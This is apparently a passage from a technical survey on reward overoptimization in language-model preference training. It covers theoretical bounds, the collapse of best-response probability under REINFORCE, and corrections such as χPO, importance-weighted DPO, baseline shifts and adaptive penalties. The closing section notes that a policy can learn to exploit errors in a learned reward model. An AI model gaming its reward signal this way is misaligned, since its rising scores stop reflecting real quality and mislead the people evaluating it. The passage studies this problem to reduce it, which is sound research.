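The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, if a policy ignores the rewards, the reward of its chosen response is Gaussian. By a standard inequality, a policy within KL divergence $K$ of this one can raise the mean by at most $K/t + ts^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $s\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so their expected reward is the average. The best of $N$ independent Gaussian rewards exceeds the mean by at most $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, which gives the second bound.

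Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit. The dataset contains a comparison of every pair in a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, and the policy chooses among the responses in that set that suit the prompt.

The formula suggests letting the KL divergence grow only as fast as $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If every response suits every prompt, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 8%.

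This may help explain the early peaks in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. Using all of the data instead of a quarter of it supports only $\log 4\approx1.4$ more units of divergence, and a weakly penalized policy can drift much further than that.

To test the scaling, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest true reward it reached. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, they fitted four functions of $M$ to the peak gain.

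| Function of $M$ | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt M$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The data clearly support slow growth, but for this model $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit almost equally well. With random Bradley-Terry labels, $\log M$ was a slightly better fit for the smallest model. $\sqrt{\log M}$ was a better fit for the larger models, which have 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

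These experiments trained reward models, not policies, so they don't test DPO. The upper bound does cover DPO within the Gaussian model, because it applies to any policy that learns only from the comparisons. But it only limits the gain and doesn't imply that quality must fall once the gain reaches the bound. The bound is also the same for perfect labels, so it reflects how many responses the data cover as well as how noisy the labels are.

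### Losing the best response despite exact gradients

A policy can also lose coverage during training, even with fresh data and no noise. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE with exact gradients and a separate logit for each response. They construct problems in which the starting policy gives the best response a probability of at least one sixth. Before the policy gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, that probability falls to about $e^{-c/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$, even though the expected reward rises throughout. Making $\varepsilon$ four times smaller squares this probability, and the training time grows in proportion to the inverse of the probability.

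A small example shows how the best response can lose probability. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. The exact gradient on each logit is the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward:

$$(0.027,\ 0.119,\ -0.146).$$

The best response's logit rises, but the second response's rises much faster because the policy produces it more often. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the best response's probability has fallen from 10% to 9.7%, while the average reward has risen from 0.73 to 0.76. In the theorem's construction, the best response's probability keeps falling until it is almost zero and the response stops contributing to the gradient.

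A KL penalty toward the starting policy does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak, with $\beta$ of order $\varepsilon$, for the final policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back strongly only once the best response has become exponentially rare.

The proposed remedy is to use a strong penalty and periodically reset the reference to the latest policy. If every round reaches its exact solution, the policy after $t$ rounds is

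$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{tR(y)/\beta},$$

the same policy that a single round with penalty $\beta/t$ would target. In the small example with $\beta=1$, the best response rises to 12.4% in the first round and overtakes the second response after 20 rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate solutions also work if each is close enough to the exact one. On most prompts, the policy then keeps producing a best response at least half as often as the starting policy did. For policies that are linear in fixed features, a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows only as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, ignoring logarithms.

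The collapse shows that on-policy training can destroy the coverage it depends on. It is not strictly overoptimization, because the reward is exact and never falls.

Resets on a fixed preference dataset lack the new responses and exact rewards that allow resets in the theorem to correct earlier mistakes. Each reset returns every $\Delta$ to zero, which restores DPO's pair weight to its starting value, so training pushes each pair apart again. It also weakens IPO's protection, because the same pair can move another $1/(2\beta)$ in log-ratio after every reset.

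Experiments on direct losses have given mixed results. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) found that TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training, moved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model further from the original reference than DPO did on dialogue data. In published AlpacaEval 2 results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, however, the two versions of TR-DPO scored 42.8% and 43.5%, compared with 40.3% for DPO.

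### Three corrections on the same model

Nguyen and colleagues compared several corrections using Llama 3.2 3B. DPO+SFT adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the DPO loss, and χPO uses a stronger penalty than KL. Importance-weighted DPO weights each pair according to how likely the current policy is to produce it. The table shows results with $\beta=0.05$ after one pass through the data. The first column shows how GPT-4 judged the model's responses against the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue data.

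| Method | Dialogue win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO+SFT | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

A more direct test of overoptimization used Reddit summaries, with a known reward model supplying both the labels and the final evaluation. At $\beta=0.01$, the performance of DPO and DPO+SFT peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while that of χPO and importance-weighted DPO did not decline.

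### Shifting the baseline

Off-policy, a baseline that is too low pulls the policy toward the data. Cao and colleagues show that a small, deliberate shift can turn this bias into a protection. Lowering the grouped-mean baseline by $\delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(\tilde R(y)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[\tilde R]+\delta)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \text{grouped-mean step} + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

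The added term is the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss on the data. It lowers the probability of responses outside the data, which amounts to assuming the worst about their quality.

Suppose the running example's data contain only A and B, in equal numbers. Starting from the uniform policy, the grouped-mean update leaves C at 31%, with $J=1.91$. With $\delta=0.1$, C's probability falls toward zero and the policy approaches (0.70, 0.30, 0), with $J=2.11$. But if C were a good response, with a reward of 3, the same shift would lower $J$ from 2.52 to 2.11.

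Cao and colleagues prove that, with the shift, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any alternative the data cover well. Without it, their guarantee requires the data to cover every candidate policy. The shift they use shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, so the target bias it introduces disappears as the dataset grows. For 10,000 prompts with eight responses each, the shift is about 0.004.

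The guarantee requires the strong assumption that, for any two candidate policies, every distribution proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the two is also a candidate. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that the corresponding guarantee for DPO+SFT fails without a similar convexity condition, which they consider unrealistic for language models. DPO+SFT did poorly in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, which is consistent with this result, though the method they tested adds the fine-tuning term to DPO instead of to a loss on rewards.

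The same kind of shift has also helped in practice. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) tunes a constant baseline to emphasize successes or failures more. The paper validates its analysis on a bandit problem and by fine-tuning language models on reasoning tasks. The method omits the KL term that Cao and colleagues' proof requires, so these results don't test the theorem. Yao and colleagues interpret the method as REINFORCE plus imitation of responses from an older policy, which agrees with the decomposition above.

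*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) objects that the shift gains stability by discarding information. To guarantee stable off-policy training, the baseline generally has to be as low as the smallest reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers then have zero weight, so the model learns only from correct ones. A smaller shift keeps more of the information in wrong answers but protects less against instability.

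### Importance-weighted DPO

Importance-weighted DPO tries to approximate training on fresh pairs without generating any. It multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

and caps this weight to control its variance. If the reference policy generated the responses and covers everything the current policy can produce, the uncapped version is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss. Nguyen and colleagues got the best summaries with a cap of about $e\approx2.7$, which gave a win rate of about 92%. A higher cap lets a few pairs dominate the batch, while a lower one restricts how far the policy can move.

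The method seems to work mostly as early stopping. During training, the responses in the dataset become less likely under the policy, so their weights shrink. If both responses in a pair lose 5 units of log-probability relative to the reference, the pair's weight falls to 0.00005 and the pair has almost no further effect on training. At $\beta=0.01$, training effectively stopped at a KL divergence of about 30, without a validation set to determine when to stop.

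This protects the model but provides no information about responses missing from the data, because they can't receive a weight. The weights also aren't true importance weights when other models wrote the responses, as in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the experiments. A simple control would be to stop ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence and compare the two models. If they were equally good, the gain would come from stopping rather than from the correction.

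### Stronger and adaptive penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty is too weak when the data has poor coverage. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference produces once in a million samples. The KL divergence is only 13.8, but the data will contain very few comparisons involving that response, so its estimated reward is unreliable. The chi-squared divergence is about a million, which reflects the lack of data much better.

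Their method, χPO, adds such a penalty by changing one line of DPO. It replaces the implicit reward $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with $\beta(z+\log z)$. At $\beta=0.05$, DPO has to multiply a response's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, to give it an implicit reward of 1. χPO has to multiply the probability by only about 17 to reach the same implicit reward.

Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization comes from missing information or from algorithms that use the available information badly. Their theorem supports the algorithmic explanation when the data cover at least one good policy, because χPO can then compete with that policy even if coverage is poor elsewhere. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the responses and that preferences follow Bradley-Terry. When no single reward fits the preferences, they prove that covering one good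 policy is not enough for any method.

The advantage is a worst-case result. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds the same weakness in KL but notes that the two divergences stay close if the policy cannot move far from the reference. The practical results are uneven. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on MT-Bench, and it trailed DPO on dialogue.

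Lee and colleagues instead adjust $\beta$ for each pair. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the policy would behave with a slightly smaller or larger $\beta$ by mixing the logits of the current and reference models. If either value would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, the method uses it for that pair. The average $\beta$ over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. The method needs no extra passes through either model.

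With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Lee and colleagues' method scored 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 40.3% and 32.6% for DPO. With Mistral 7B, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.8% to 35.6%, but the Arena-Hard score rose only from 16.3% to 17.2%. On dialogue data, the method's best result was also better than DPO's.

The reason the rule works is less clear. ε-DPO tends to raise $\beta$ for pairs with small implicit reward differences, while the earlier β-DPO raises it for pairs with large ones. Both beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where β-DPO scored 43.4%. Since opposite rules both helped, these scores don't show which pairs need a stronger penalty.

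### Fresh responses from the current policy

Labeling fresh responses is the most direct way to repair missing coverage. If the policy starts producing bad responses that nobody has compared, these soon appear in new pairs, and training can lower their probability. According to Nguyen and colleagues, both online and offline methods overoptimized in experiments by Tang, Guo and others in 2024, but online methods lost less quality at a given KL divergence.

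In the same experiments, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the weaker penalty in offline losses. Online training changes the responses, the labels and the effective penalty together, so its advantage alone does not show which of these caused it. Training offline on the online run's responses, with the same labels, would help separate the effect of the data from the effect of sampling responses from the current policy.

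New responses must also be judged, usually by a learned reward model. That model was itself trained on a limited set of comparisons, so the policy can still learn to exploit its errors. BRAIn's scores show a gap between its training reward model and a separate judge, and adding responses without improving the reward model cannot close a gap like this. A rising score under the training reward model is therefore not a reason to keep training.
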